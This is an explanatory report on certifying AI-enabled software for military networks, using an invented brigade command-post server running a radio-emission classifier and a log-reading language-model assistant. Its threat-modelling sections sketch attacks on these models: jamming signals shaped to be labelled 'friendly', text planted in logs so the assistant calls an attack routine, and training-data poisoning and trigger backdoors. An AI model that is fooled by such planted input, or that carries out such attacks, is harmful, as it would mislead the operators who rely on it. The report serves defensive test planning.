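# Certifying AI-enabled software for military networks under cyber attack and electronic interference

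## What certification means on a military network

Before software may run on a military network, someone has to decide that the risk of running it is acceptable. For ordinary software, that decision depends mostly on security, meaning who could break in, what they could reach from there, and how soon the operators would notice. Software that contains a machine-learning model carries further risks because its output is an estimate drawn from patterns in data, and an enemy can attack the data, radio signals or text behind that estimate without breaking into the computer.

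"Certification" is used loosely for at least four separate decisions, usually made by different people, and a system can pass one but fail the next. American terms dominate the subject because the United States has published more of its procedure than its allies have. The US Defense Department, which runs that procedure, has used the name Department of War since September 2025, when President Trump rebranded it by executive order. A formal change of name needs an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

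### Office, classified and tactical networks

The office network carries email, personnel files, travel claims and planning documents. The United States calls much of this "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but not for public release either. Computing power is plentiful because the work runs in large data centres reached by fixed cable. The network is exposed because it is large and connects to the public internet. Millions of people have accounts, and any of them can open a malicious attachment.

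Classified networks are kept separate from the internet. The main American ones are SIPRNet, for secret material, and JWICS, for top secret, with further enclaves for special access programmes that only a short list of people may enter. Their servers, too, mostly sit in data centres with good links. Outsiders have a much harder time getting in, so more of the danger comes from insiders and from what the network's own staff bring in. Every model, update and security patch has to come from a less secret system through a guarded transfer point.

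For cloud services, the Defense Department grades these environments by "impact level". Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest for sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

Tactical radio networks join command posts, vehicles, aircraft and soldiers in the field. They often carry secret data as well, so the categories overlap, but the physical conditions are quite different. The computer has to fit in a vehicle and run off a generator, and the radio and satellite links come and go. A National Academies committee examined these conditions for the US Air Force and Space Force in *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Many commercial tools for maintaining AI models assume a constant, fast connection to a cloud,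 and the committee judged that this assumption fails in most of the services' operational environments, above all in a crisis. It also found that computing hardware varies so much between platforms that engineers have to pay for a custom fit each time.

Unlike a cable in an office building, a tactical network is also exposed to anyone within range, who can receive its transmissions with an antenna or add their own with a transmitter.

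### Intrusion, jamming, spoofing and direction-finding

Intrusion is the familiar kind of cyber attack. An attacker gains unauthorized access to a computer through a software flaw, a stolen password or a compromised supplier, then reads, alters or destroys what is stored there.

Jamming drowns out a signal with interference. In open space, the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. If a jammer 5 km from the receiver and a friendly radio 10 km away transmit at the same power, the interference arrives four times as strong as the message. Terrain, antennas and radio design all change this ratio, sometimes by a lot. In spoofing, the attacker sends a false signal that the receiver takes for a real one, such as a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal that shifts a vehicle's apparent position.

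An enemy can use direction-finding to locate a radio transmitter without transmitting anything. One receiver measures the bearing from which the signal arrives, a second receiver elsewhere measures another, and the two lines cross near the transmitter. A third bearing tightens the estimate. The people transmitting get no warning until they are hit. Units therefore go silent, and software that needs to contact a distant server every few seconds can give away the command post's position.

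The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), a manual of electromagnetic-warfare techniques, describes these dangers in sequence. Enemy forces first gather information on American units. As they locate and identify these units, they set priorities for jamming their communications, entering their radio networks by deception and disrupting normal traffic. They may combine all this with shelling or missile fire. The manual divides the Army's own electromagnetic warfare into attack, protection and support. Support means searching for, intercepting, identifying and locating sources of radio energy, which is an obvious use for a machine-learning model.

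Militaries plan hacking and jamming together, though the two need different specialists, partly because they share a medium. The U.S. Army field manual *FM 3-12* (2021) points out that Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite links are both computer networks and radio transmissions. Radio equipment can also deliver a cyber attack. *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) gives the example of the EC-130H Compass Call, an aircraft that normally jams radars and communications but has also transmitted computer code to wireless devices. An attacker can use this method to get data packets into a Wi-Fi network that has no internet connection. Conversely, modern radars and radios use software to shape what they transmit, so an attacker who gains control of the software can also control the signal.

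By 2022, the American services also wanted to gain access to targets by radio because the usual routes had become harder to hack, according to DefenseScoop's *Services working to convergence EW, cyber warfare capabilities* (2022).

Military organisations have been slower to merge cyber and electronic warfare than the technology has. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that integration was inconsistent across the services. In the Army, at least on paper, it reaches down to the brigade, where one staff section includes electromagnetic-warfare specialists, spectrum managers and people trained in cyberspace operations. Testing software against intrusion and jamming separately misses the combined attack that a competent enemy would aim for.

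### An invented command post

It helps to have one system in view. The following example is invented, and so are its details.

A brigade of a few thousand soldiers has a command post in a group of vehicles. One of them carries a rugged server with modest graphics-processor capacity. The server connects to the brigade's radios, a satellite terminal and, when the links are up, the division headquarters. It holds two models.

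The first is an emission classifier. Receivers around the brigade's area record snippets of radio energy, and the model labels each one as a friendly radio, civilian phone mast, enemy radar, enemy jammer or unknown. The electromagnetic-warfare staff use the labels to work out who is transmitting and where.

The second is a language-model assistant. It reads thousands of lines of logs an hour from the brigade's network equipment and answers questions from the signal staff, such as why a radio relay dropped out or whether a run of failed logins looks like an attack. It runs on the server because the staff couldn't reach a model in a distant data centre if the link failed.

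An enemy can supply part of the input to both models, a weakness the rest of the server lacks. A jammer's operator chooses some of the signals that the classifier's receivers pick up, and an intruder who controls one device on the network can add text to the logs that the other model reads.

### Four judgements under one name

| Judgement | The question | Who answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation to operate (ATO) | Is the security risk of running this system acceptable? | The authorising official, a named senior person |
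| Permission to connect | May this system join this network, given the risk to everyone else on it? | Whoever owns or runs the network |
| Developmental testing | Does the system meet its technical specification? | The programme office, with its engineers and testers |
| Operational testing | Can real users do the mission with it in realistic conditions? | A test organisation independent of the programme |

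An authorization to operate (ATO) is a formal acceptance of security risk. In the United States, it is the second-to-last step of the Risk Management Framework (RMF), a process for choosing, checking and monitoring security controls. It comes after the controls are assessed and before monitoring, which continues for as long as the system runs. The Defense Department announced in September 2025 that it would replace the RMF with the five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC).

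AI systems are not exempt from the usual process, which the department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts for them. The guide sets no expectations for how well an AI system performs, and refers readers to other documents for those. Under the guide, the authorising official should weigh test results along with the security evidence, so performance can affect the decision, but there is no pass mark. An official could follow the guide faithfully and authorise the invented server when nobody has measured how often the classifier mistakes a jammer for a phone mast.

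The boundary between security and performance is blurry. American practice divides security into confidentiality (who can read the information), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether it is there when someone needs it). A jammer makes information unavailable without breaking into any system, and a spoofer corrupts a classifier's input without changing any file on the server. Whether such events count as security failures or poor performance depends largely on who does the assessment.

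Permission to connect is a separate decision because the risk falls on other people. The brigade may accept a flaw in its own server, but the division may not, because the flaw would expose the division's network. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants this permission for the American military's long-distance backbone, and it normally expects an ATO first. The network's owner learns from this process how the server will behave towards other systems on the network, but not whether the server is useful or what it does once the connection drops.

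Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. In the Air Force version that the National Academies described, testers check that the system meets its technical specifications and the contract. These checks don't establish whether the specifications were the right ones. Suppose the contract requires the classifier to label 95% of a library of recorded signals correctly. The model can meet that requirement and still do badly in a valley where the echoes differ from those in the library.

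Operational testing is meant to catch this. Representative users operate the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and independent evaluators judge whether they can accomplish the mission. It is the most informative of the four and the rarest, because it requires troops, ranges and people who can play a convincing enemy. Its results apply only to the version tested.

Traditionally the Air Force completed developmental testing before it began operational testing. A system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing, and one that passed went to the field. The National Academies committee concluded that this arrangement had served aircraft well for 70 years but fails for AI. It also found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, and quoted a speaker who told it "We are not classically trained to do this". These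 findings date from 2023 and concern one military department, so they are weak evidence about practice across the whole military in late 2026. But the underlying problem remains, because the sequence assumes a finished product and AI software keeps changing after it is fielded.

### What is different about a learned model

Much of the hypothetical server is ordinary. Its operating system, user accounts and network ports have the usual flaws and the usual remedies. The Defense Department calls this the infrastructure layer and treats it much like any other system. The models that run on it are harder to certify.

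Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, so if the log viewer shows the wrong time, someone can find the line responsible. The classifier's behaviour comes from its training data, through millions of numerical weights that the training process adjusted until the labels came out right. No line in it states what a jammer looks like, and an inspector who reads every weight will learn almost nothing about how the model will label an emission that was absent from the training data. The National Academies committee called it a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training and behave in unanticipated ways. The training data also needs protection, because anyone who tampers with it can change the classifier's behaviour without touching the program.

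A small change to an input can flip a model's output. One wrong character in a password does the same in ordinary software, but the programmer intended that, whereas a model's sensitivity is a by-product. For example, a very simple classifier might take 2,000 numbers describing a radio snippet, multiply each by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05, and add up the results. A total above zero means "jammer", and one below zero means "friendly". If a jammer's snippet scores 0.8, changing each of the 2,000 numbers by just 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the total, reduces the score by 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1.0, to −0.2, and the label becomes "friendly". Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

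Real models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave roughly like one near any particular input. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with random noise and still fail when it meets a disturbance no stronger than that noise but designed to fool it.

Models are also repaired differently. To fix a flaw in an ordinary program, the supplier changes a few lines, and testers can concentrate on what those lines affect. A model's owners can put filters or rules around it, but to fix the model itself they have to retrain or replace it, which may change its answers on inputs that nobody had complained about. According to the National Academies committee, a responsible repair involves noticing that behaviour in the field has drifted from what was expected, retraining on the new observations, and then evaluating the new model under both the old and the new conditions.

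Every stage of that is awkward at the command post. Retraining needs recordings of the signals the classifier got wrong. A receiver covering 20 MHz of spectrum produces about 80 megabytes of raw data a second (20 million samples at four bytes each). Sending one second of recording over a one-megabit radio link takes nearly eleven minutes, and the enemy can take bearings on the brigade's transmissions throughout.

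An approval for a learned model can therefore become outdated in two ways. First, the model can change. The Defense Department acknowledges that AI systems may change continually while in operation, through new training data, additional models or a different technical approach. Second, the conditions in which the model operates can change. For example, if an enemy starts using a new radio, the classifier's accuracy can change even though its software has not.

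### AI on American military networks in 2026

All this now concerns more than specialists, because military AI grew beyond a few trial projects in about a year. On 9 December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, starting with a government version of Google's Gemini (Chief Digital and AI Office, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The department reported more than a million users after two months (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*) and 1.6 million by late June 2026 (Chief Digital and AI Office, 2026).

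In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. He said the department had roughly 80,000 generative AI users when the second Trump administration began (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported an official's claim that is hard to reconcile with Mazol's total, since the portal cannot have had more users in one week than it has ever had. One official was presumably counting something other than individual people. Either way, more than half of the workforce has tried it.

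On 31 August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government joined Gemini on the portal. The Department of War release on ChatGPT Mil describes it as accredited at IL5 and meant for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Although the public already knew ChatGPT, the military version took months to arrive. Work on a version for controlled information began in February, and in June an OpenAI official expected deployment in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

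Signing an agreement with an AI supplier is different from accepting the risk of a particular system, but headlines about "cleared" AI tend to conflate the two. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that the firms' AIs were "now approved" for those networks. However, the department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says that the companies will provide resources to deploy their products and does not mention an authorisation to operate. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies had yet to settle the details of their contracts, and the announcements did not say when the models would be available.

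Some commercial models were already running on classified systems, and the dispute over one of them shows how abruptly a model can be replaced. Anthropic's Claude ran inside Maven, Palantir's military data and targeting system. Anthropic wanted contract terms that barred certain uses in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department refused, insisted that the model be available for all lawful purposes, and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district judge ruled against the designation in August 2026, and a second case was still before an appeals court in September.

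By then the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers' models and expected to finish within the month, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. This is the impression of one official from a party to the lawsuit, not a test result, but it suggests that the users noticed they had been given a different tool.

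Very little of this activity resembles the hypothetical command post. An impact level grades a cloud service by the sensitivity of the data it may hold. It does not measure how a model behaves when the satellite link fails or when the enemy writes its input. For a server in a vehicle, the officials must first write down what it has to withstand.

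## Stating the conditions and threats the software must withstand

A requirement that the command-post server "works in a contested environment" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify what the enemy is transmitting and from how far away, what the enemy knows about the models, how long the satellite link has been down, or how many wrong labels the staff will tolerate before they stop looking at the screen. Someone has to specify these conditions before the contract is signed, because the supplier will build what it is paid to build.

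The American procedure is in the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), Manual 5000.103, which took effect on 25 February 2026 and covers all the department's systems, including prototypes. Under the manual, testers measure performance in representative contested conditions, including disrupted, disconnected, intermittent and low-bandwidth links. Each programme has to supply its own figures.

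### The mission-based cyber risk assessment

A working group of engineers, testers, intelligence staff and operators plans the testing. *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace*, a web page from the Department of War office that oversees this testing, lists six activities that the group repeats as the system changes. Five cover requirements, threats, the attack surface, critical functions and earlier test results. The group uses the findings from these in the sixth, the mission-based cyber risk assessment, to rank possible attacks by their effect on the mission and decide what to test.

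The group first identifies the mission-critical functions, which the manual defines as those that would make the system worse at its core job if compromised. On the invented server, these include warning the staff about enemy jammers but not displaying fan speeds. The group then traces the hardware, software and links that each critical function needs, some of which may belong to other organisations.

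The attack surface is every point where an attacker could get into or influence the system. The manual has a checklist for this, but its entry on AI lists only poisoning of the training data and model parameters, "altered analytics and other attacks", and theft of the model by extraction. A separate entry covers attacks through the radio spectrum. Neither entry mentions a jammer whose signal is shaped to fool a classifier, or text planted in a log for a language model to read, although "other attacks" is broad enough to include both.

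*Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) shows how a group might rate what it finds, using a fictional emergency-vehicle system. Standard is a cyber-testing official at the Pentagon but was speaking in a personal capacity. Each way into the system gets a score from 1 to 5 for technical feasibility and another for threat, meaning the enemy's ability and interest. The USB ports on the vehicle terminals score 4 for threat, because the enemy is good at attacks using removable media, but only 1 for feasibility, because the ports are disabled and filled with epoxy. The supply chain scores 5 on both.

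The brigade's antennas can't be sealed because they have to accept whatever signals arrive, so attacks through them would score high on feasibility. The threat score is harder to set. Intelligence staff may know a great deal about the enemy's jammers but nothing about whether the enemy has tried to fool a classifier. In that case the group should record the threat as unknown, because a low score would move the attack down the list only for lack of evidence.

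The group next joins these points into attack paths, the sequences of steps that lead from a way in to damage to the mission. Here are two for the invented command post:

- The enemy trains a classifier similar to the brigade's, designs a jamming signal that it labels "friendly radio", and transmits that signal near the brigade. The server applies the same label, and the staff never look for the jammer.
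- An intruder takes over one network switch and writes misleading text into its logs. The language-model assistant tells the signal staff that a run of failed logins is routine maintenance.

An enemy could jam a relay while using planted text to blame the disruption on terrain. The manual calls for tests of several weaknesses exploited at once, so the list of threats should include this combined attack.

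People playing the attacker and the defender then work through the paths with operators and design engineers in a wargame. They produce detailed attack scenarios, a ranked list of likely vulnerabilities, and recommendations for fixes and tests. In Standard's example, one finding is that an attacker cuts off the navigation data to a vehicle's display. This harms the mission of managing the vehicle fleet, and the impact is rated as high. A wargame can only reveal attacks that a participant thinks of, and the manual sensibly states that the wargame's results should inform later testing without limiting it.

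The division of labour could still leave some threats untested. The manual defines a cyberspace threat as one that does harm "through an information system", by means such as unauthorised access or denial of service. Cyber testers could decide that an odd waveform falls outside this definition and leave it to the electronic-warfare testers, who might regard the classifier as a software problem.

### Attacks on the model from MITRE's ATLAS

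The working group can fill out the thin AI entry with *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It is maintained by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The July 2026 release groups its techniques under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims such as gaining access or avoiding detection. Each technique has a maturity label. Roughly, "feasible" means it works in research, "demonstrated" means someone has shown it works against a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

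| ATLAS technique | At the invented command post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Physical environment access | The enemy transmits within range of the receivers and so changes what the classifier gets | Demonstrated |
| Evade AI model | A jammer's operator shapes its signal until the label becomes "friendly" | Realized |
| Training data poisoning | Someone mislabels recordings in the library that trains the classifier | Realized |
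| Manipulate AI model | An altered copy of a model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears | Realized |
| Denial of AI service | A flood of log lines ties up the server's graphics processor | Demonstrated |
| Erode AI model integrity | Repeated wrong labels teach the staff to ignore the classifier | Realized |

These labels are weak evidence about attacks on radio systems. The catalogue's description of evasion mentions malware detectors and face or fingerprint checks, and the contributors thanked in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) are mostly banks, software companies and security firms. "Realized" therefore doesn't mean that anyone has fooled a military signal classifier in the field. But an army that had done so would be unlikely to publish it, so a low label is a poor reason to drop an attack from the list. Cunningham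 and Dotter also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, after a phase of work that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. A working group should note which release it used and check later ones for additions.

### An operating envelope with holes in it

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the system has to perform as promised. For the invented server it might look like this:

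| Condition | Full performance required | Behaviour required beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Link to division headquarters | At any quality, including 72 hours with no link | Keep running and show the age of the last update |
| Interference at the receiver | Up to one-tenth of the power of the signal being labelled | Label the signal "unknown" and warn of poor reception |
| Emitter types | The 60 types on a dated list | Label anything else "unknown" |
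| User workload | One operator checking up to 40 alerts a day alongside other duties | Rank the alerts and hold back the least urgent |

The third column matters as much as the second. A model trained on 60 types of emitter tends to classify a new signal as one of them, so engineers have to build in an "unknown" output and testers have to check it. The software also has to meet the requirements in every row at the same time. A dead link, heavy interference and an overloaded operator are likely to occur in the same hour, because the same enemy is causing all three.

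A table like this would nearly be enough for an aircraft. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a physical system's behaviour mostly changes slowly inside its envelope, and engineers know where the exceptions are. They know from physics to expect trouble near the speed of sound, and from research on human conversation to expect it when the delay on a voice link approaches 200 milliseconds. But many learned models can produce unacceptable results anywhere inside the envelope, and in most cases no theory predicts where.

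Suppose the classifier recognises an enemy jammer when interference is at 2% and 10% of the signal's power, but fails at 6% when a particular phone mast is also transmitting. A tester who checked only the two ends of the range would assume that the classifier also worked between them. The guidebook criticises standard test designs for estimating performance between tested points in this way, which makes a learned model look more predictable than it is.

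A finer grid of tests has limited benefit. Ten levels for each of the four conditions already make 10,000 combinations, and testing them all could still miss a failure, because two snippets that differ by far less than one grid step can get different labels.

This is a general argument about machine learning, and testers have to find out how large or common the holes are in a given model. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching for the worst cases with attacks in which each result guides the next attempt. The requirement should therefore set a minimum level of performance for each important combination of conditions, as well as an overall average. The envelope should describe any holes that testers find in words an operator can use, such as "unreliable near this type of mast".

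### A false-alarm rate the staff can live with

Suppose the classifier examines one million signal segments a day, and 20 of them come from a hostile emitter. The specification requires 95% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The classifier catches 0.95 × 20 = 19 of the hostile segments. It also raises a false alert on 0.1% of the other 999,980, or about 1,000. The staff get an alert every 85 seconds on average, and fewer than 2 in 100 are real.

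Whoever wrote that specification started from the model. It makes more sense to start from the staff. If they can check *C* alerts a day, *N* is the number of segments, *H* is the number of hostile ones and *d* is the detection rate, then the highest false-alarm rate they can handle is

*f* = (*C* − *dH*) / (*N* − *H*)

If staff can check 40 alerts a day, *f* = (40 − 19) / 999,980, or about 0.0021%. That is one false alarm in roughly 48,000 segments, almost 50 times stricter than the specification. Because this rate is an average, the staff would still be overloaded on nearly half of all days. To stay within 40 alerts on about 19 days in 20, they need an average of about 14 false alarms a day, or one in 71,000 segments. Proving a rate that low takes a lot of recorded traffic, which the test plan has to include.

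The limit depends as much on the staff's time as on the model. If a better display cut each check from ten minutes to two, the same people could handle 200 alerts, and the limit would relax to about one in 5,500.

The one-in-71,000 figure assumes that false alarms are independent, and they usually aren't. A phone mast that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a second later. This can help the staff if the software merges repeated alerts from one place, because an operator then dismisses the mast only once. The requirement should therefore count the alerts that reach a person, using traffic recorded in a place similar to where the brigade will operate.

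Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold for labeling a segment hostile, but it will then miss more hostile segments. That may be acceptable if all 20 segments come from one emitter and the misses are independent, because a classifier that catches only 60% of segments then has about a one in 90 million chance of missing the emitter. In that case, the original specification demands too high a detection rate and allows far too many false alarms. But if the classifier wasn't trained on that type of radio, it may miss all 20 segments, and if the segments come from 20 different emitters, each miss leaves an emitter undetected. Only people who know the mission can say which case matters to them.

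The enemy can also raise the number of false alarms. ATLAS lists chaff, junk inputs that trigger detections and waste analysts' time, and a few cheap decoy transmitters might have the same effect here. The specification needs a second limit on false alarms for days when the enemy is trying to flood the alert list.

### Accuracy, attackers and fallbacks

Accuracy alone is close to useless for rare events. The classifier in the example makes about 1,001 mistakes in a million segments, so it is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would make 20 mistakes and be 99.998% accurate. The guidebook illustrates this with an imaginary terrorism predictor that always predicts "no attack". It recommends measuring precision, the share of alerts that are real, and recall, the share of real cases caught. It also warns against combining the two into a single score that weighs them equally,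 because commanders seldom consider them equally important.

One-sided incentives also cause problems. In another of the guidebook's examples, a contract rewards the supplier of a chemical-weapons detector only for catching attacks, so the supplier trains it until it raises too many false alarms to be usable. Comparisons with people are also risky because they are ambiguous. "Detects targets as well as humans" could refer to the best operator or the average one, on a good day or at the end of a night shift.

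A requirement to "resist adversarial signals" cannot be tested until someone describes the attacker. ATLAS distinguishes an attacker who has the model itself, and can tune an attack against it, from one who develops the attack on a substitute and hopes it also works on the real model. The first kind is more dangerous, and a military programme should probably assume it, because if every brigade carries the same classifier, capturing one server lets the enemy practise attacks against all of them.

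A usable requirement for the invented server might be that the system labels the enemy's emitter "hostile" or "unknown" in at least 80% of transmissions when the enemy holds a copy of the classifier, has had a month to prepare, and transmits at 100 watts from no closer than 5 km. The 2026 manual requires tests to cover the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action, so the requirements should normally include at least two such descriptions of the threat.

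Requirements also tend to leave out what happens after the model fails. One top-level requirement in Standard's example is to "maintain mission capability despite system compromises". That is a reasonable heading, but a tester needs to know which capability, how much of it, and how soon.

The guidebook describes one design that makes those questions answerable. A monitor checks the learned model's inputs and outputs and switches to a simpler, more dependable model when either looks unfamiliar. This design requires additional tests of whether the monitor detects problems in time, whether the switch works, and whether the substitute is good enough for the job. At the command post, the substitute may be two soldiers with a spectrum display and a list of known frequencies. The requirement could give them 15 minutes to identify the ten strongest signals by hand, which they will manage only if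 the brigade keeps training them to work without the classifier.

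## Drawing the system boundary and assembling the security evidence

Once the programme has written down what the server must withstand, it has to show an authorising official that the security is good enough. In the United States, it does this with a security authorisation package, a file of evidence covering everything inside the authorisation boundary. The position of this boundary matters a good deal for an AI system because it helps determine who must deal with each fault.

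### The seven steps of the RMF

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), Instruction 8510.01, sets out the department's version of the RMF. The invented command-post server would go through its seven steps like this:

1. **Prepare.** The programme names the responsible people, lists the kinds of information the server will handle, and traces where each kind comes from and goes.
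2. **Categorise.** It rates the harm that would follow if someone read, altered or cut off that information.
3. **Select.** It chooses controls to match the ratings. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on who can log in.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
5. **Assess.** An assessor checks whether the controls work.
6. **Authorise.** The authorising official reads the package and decides.
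7. **Monitor.** The programme watches the controls and the risk for as long as the server runs.

The CSRMC, the announced replacement for the RMF, keeps most of this structure. A chart in the Department of Defense's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* groups the first three RMF steps into a design phase and gives each of the others its own phase: build, test, onboard and operations. A programme that organises its evidence by the RMF steps should therefore lose little if the new process takes over halfway through. The *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* from CSIAC, a Pentagon-sponsored information centre, records no replacement for Instruction 8510.01 up to 3 August 2026.

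### Rating the harm

The programme rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, each by the harm its loss would do. Roughly, limited harm means a low rating, serious harm a moderate one, and severe or catastrophic harm a high one.

On the invented server, the library of known emitters rates high for confidentiality, because a leak would show the enemy which of its radars and jammers the army can recognise. The classifier's labels rate high for integrity, because a false label can hide a jammer. They rate only moderate for availability, because two soldiers with a spectrum display can do the labelling for a while. The network logs rate moderate for confidentiality and integrity, and low for availability. The server takes the highest rating in each category, so it rates high for confidentiality and integrity, and moderate for availability.

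That last rating assumes the two soldiers stay trained. If the brigade stops training them, availability should be rated high, and the programme must then provide the official with stronger controls for keeping the server running.

A model's outputs can also be more sensitive than its inputs. One "friendly radio" label reveals little, but a month of them plotted on a map shows where the brigade usually puts its command posts. The Department of Defense tailoring guide for AI systems recommends that owners examine the outputs at least at every re-authorisation and consider whether the system needs a higher rating.

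### The model gets no authorisation of its own

Under the guide's central ruling, the infrastructure layer needs an ATO but the model does not. The guide treats a model as technology "below the system level", which cannot run unless a larger system hosts it. The host goes through all the RMF steps, while the model goes through a shorter parallel process called Assess Only. In that process, a cybersecurity team identifies the requirements that apply to the model and tailors and checks the controls, but nobody signs a separate acceptance of risk.

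The results then go into the host's package. They include the model's source and training background, scan and test results, change records and a list of software components. An assessor reviews the combined package, and the authorising official then makes one decision about the whole.

The two routes are evidently hard to tell apart. The U.S. Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025) exists partly to give staff simple definitions and case scenarios for deciding which one a technology should take.

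The ruling matters most after the first approval. Under the guide, adding a model to an approved system usually won't require a new authorisation as long as the cybersecurity team finds no unacceptable risk, though the authorising official has the final say. So the brigade could replace its log-reading assistant with another supplier's model and keep the same ATO.

Assessing the host and the classifier separately saves a lot of work. Suppose, with invented figures, that assessing the host takes 300 staff hours, assessing the classifier takes 40, and the supplier retrains the classifier every month. Separate assessments would take 300 + 12 × 40 = 780 hours in the first year. Reopening the whole package for each new version would take 12 × 340 = 4,080 hours, about five times as many. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll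 (2026) relays complaints that the existing ATO process is slow and duplicative, and calls federal compliance a major barrier between advanced commercial technology and the troops. Reassessing the host every time the classifier is retrained would make the process slower and more duplicative.

The split also allows reuse. The guide says programmes should store models in a secure catalogue where other missions can find and adapt them, and the evidence for a model in that catalogue can go into the package of every host that runs it. Another reason for the split is that a security assessor knows how to judge a badly configured server but has no particular basis for saying whether a classifier that misses one jammer in twenty is good enough.

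### Choosing controls for a model

The controls come from a large catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. The guide's appendix marks each suggested control as relevant to the infrastructure layer, the model or both. The model controls were the main addition in version 2. Here are five that the guide marks for models, applied to the invented server:

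- **Least privilege (AC-6)** gives each person and program only the access that its job requires. The assistant can read the logs but cannot delete them or change a router's settings.
- **Software, firmware and information integrity (SI-7)** catches tampering. Engineers compute a digital fingerprint of the approved file of weights, and the server compares fingerprints before it loads the file. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint.
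- **Retention of previous configurations (CM-2(3))** keeps the last approved classifier on the server, so that the staff can return to it when a new one misbehaves.
- **Information input validation (SI-10)** rejects input of the wrong form, such as a radio snippet with an impossible sample rate.
- **Fail in known state (SC-24)** governs what happens in a crash. If the classifier stops, the display should go blank and say so. It should not leave the last set of labels on the screen.

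These five measures are useful, but they are familiar from ordinary software and protect a model mainly as they would any other file or program. A matching fingerprint proves that the server has loaded the approved weights, but not that those weights were sound. Input validation will pass a jamming signal shaped to fool the classifier, or misleading English in a log line, because both inputs are well formed.

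The lists also leave a gap where this server is most exposed. None of the guide's tables includes SC-40, the control in NIST's catalogue against interference and deception on wireless links. Adding it would help the brigade's own radios but do little for the classifier, because SC-40 relies heavily on cryptography between friendly stations and the classifier has to process signals from unknown ones. In the list for systems in use, the guide marks contingency plans, training and testing for the infrastructure layer only. A programme that followed the marks literally would plan for server failure but not for a classifier that became unreliable while the server was still running.

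The guide offers the lists as a starting point, so a programme can tailor them by adding or removing controls. The development list includes a general control on security engineering (SA-8) and all 33 of its enhancements. These suit a team building its own model, but a team that buys a finished model can't apply most of them. The list also includes privacy notices, which the programme can presumably drop for recordings of enemy radars but should consider more carefully for recordings of civilian phone masts. The programme must document any control it drops as a deviation in the security plan, and it cannot use tailoring to skip an RMF step.

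### Cloud, on-premises, edge and weapon-system hosts

The model goes through Assess Only wherever it runs. What changes is the host's route to authorisation.

Some of the authorisation work is already done for a system hosted on an authorised commercial cloud service. The Defense Information Systems Agency issues a provisional authorisation for the service, and a mission's authorising official can build on it but must still authorise the mission's own use of the service. FedRAMP, the civilian federal cloud approval, counts as Impact Level 2, which covers public information. With additional military controls, it can reach Impact Level 4, which covers controlled unclassified information.

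The owner of an on-premises server has no such head start and takes the hardware through the RMF from the beginning. The owner of a weapon system does the same, but must also consult a separate security guide for control systems and comply with the department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

Edge computing means running software near where the data is produced, such as on a drone or in a vehicle. The route for a model on an edge device depends on whether the device has its own authorisation. If it does, the model's evidence goes into the device's authorisation package. If the device went through Assess Only, the evidence for both goes into the package of the larger system that includes them.

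The hypothetical server could fit more than one of these descriptions. It is a conventional server, so its owner could authorise it as on-premises hardware. It is also installed in a vehicle, and the brigade might prefer to treat it as one component of a command-post network that already has an ATO. The second option is quicker, but the official reviewing the server would also be responsible for dozens of other devices in the same package and may spend little time on the classifier. If the staff later let the classifier's labels trigger a jammer automatically, the weapon-system rules might also apply, even though the model would be the same.

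### Connections across the boundary

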